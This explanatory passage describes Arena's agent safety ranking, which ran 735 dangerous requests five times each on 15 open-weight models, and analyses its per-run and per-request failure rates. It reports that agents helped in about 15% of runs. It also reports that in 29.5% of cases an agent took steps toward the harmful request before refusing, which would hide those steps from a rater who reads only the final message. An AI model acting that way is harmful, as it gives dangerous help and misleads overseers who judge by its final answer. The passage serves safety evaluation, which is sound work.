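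Arena's agent safety ranking of December 2026 uses requests with a known right response, as the second step of the validation procedure does. 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, all of which an agent should refuse. Arena ran each request five times on 15 models with downloadable weights, in an environment cut off from the internet, and had other AI models judge whether the agent had helped. The agents helped in about 15% of runs, but the average model helped at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. The average model would therefore pass a 20% limit on the share of runs in which it helped, but fail the same limit on the share of requests it helped with at least once.

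If every request had the same 15% chance of success on each try, 56% of requests would succeed at least once in five tries (1 − 0.85^5). The much lower figure suggests that a model's failures are concentrated on certain requests, which a developer can look for and fix. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took a step towards carrying out the request before refusing, so someone who rated only its final message would have seen just the refusal.
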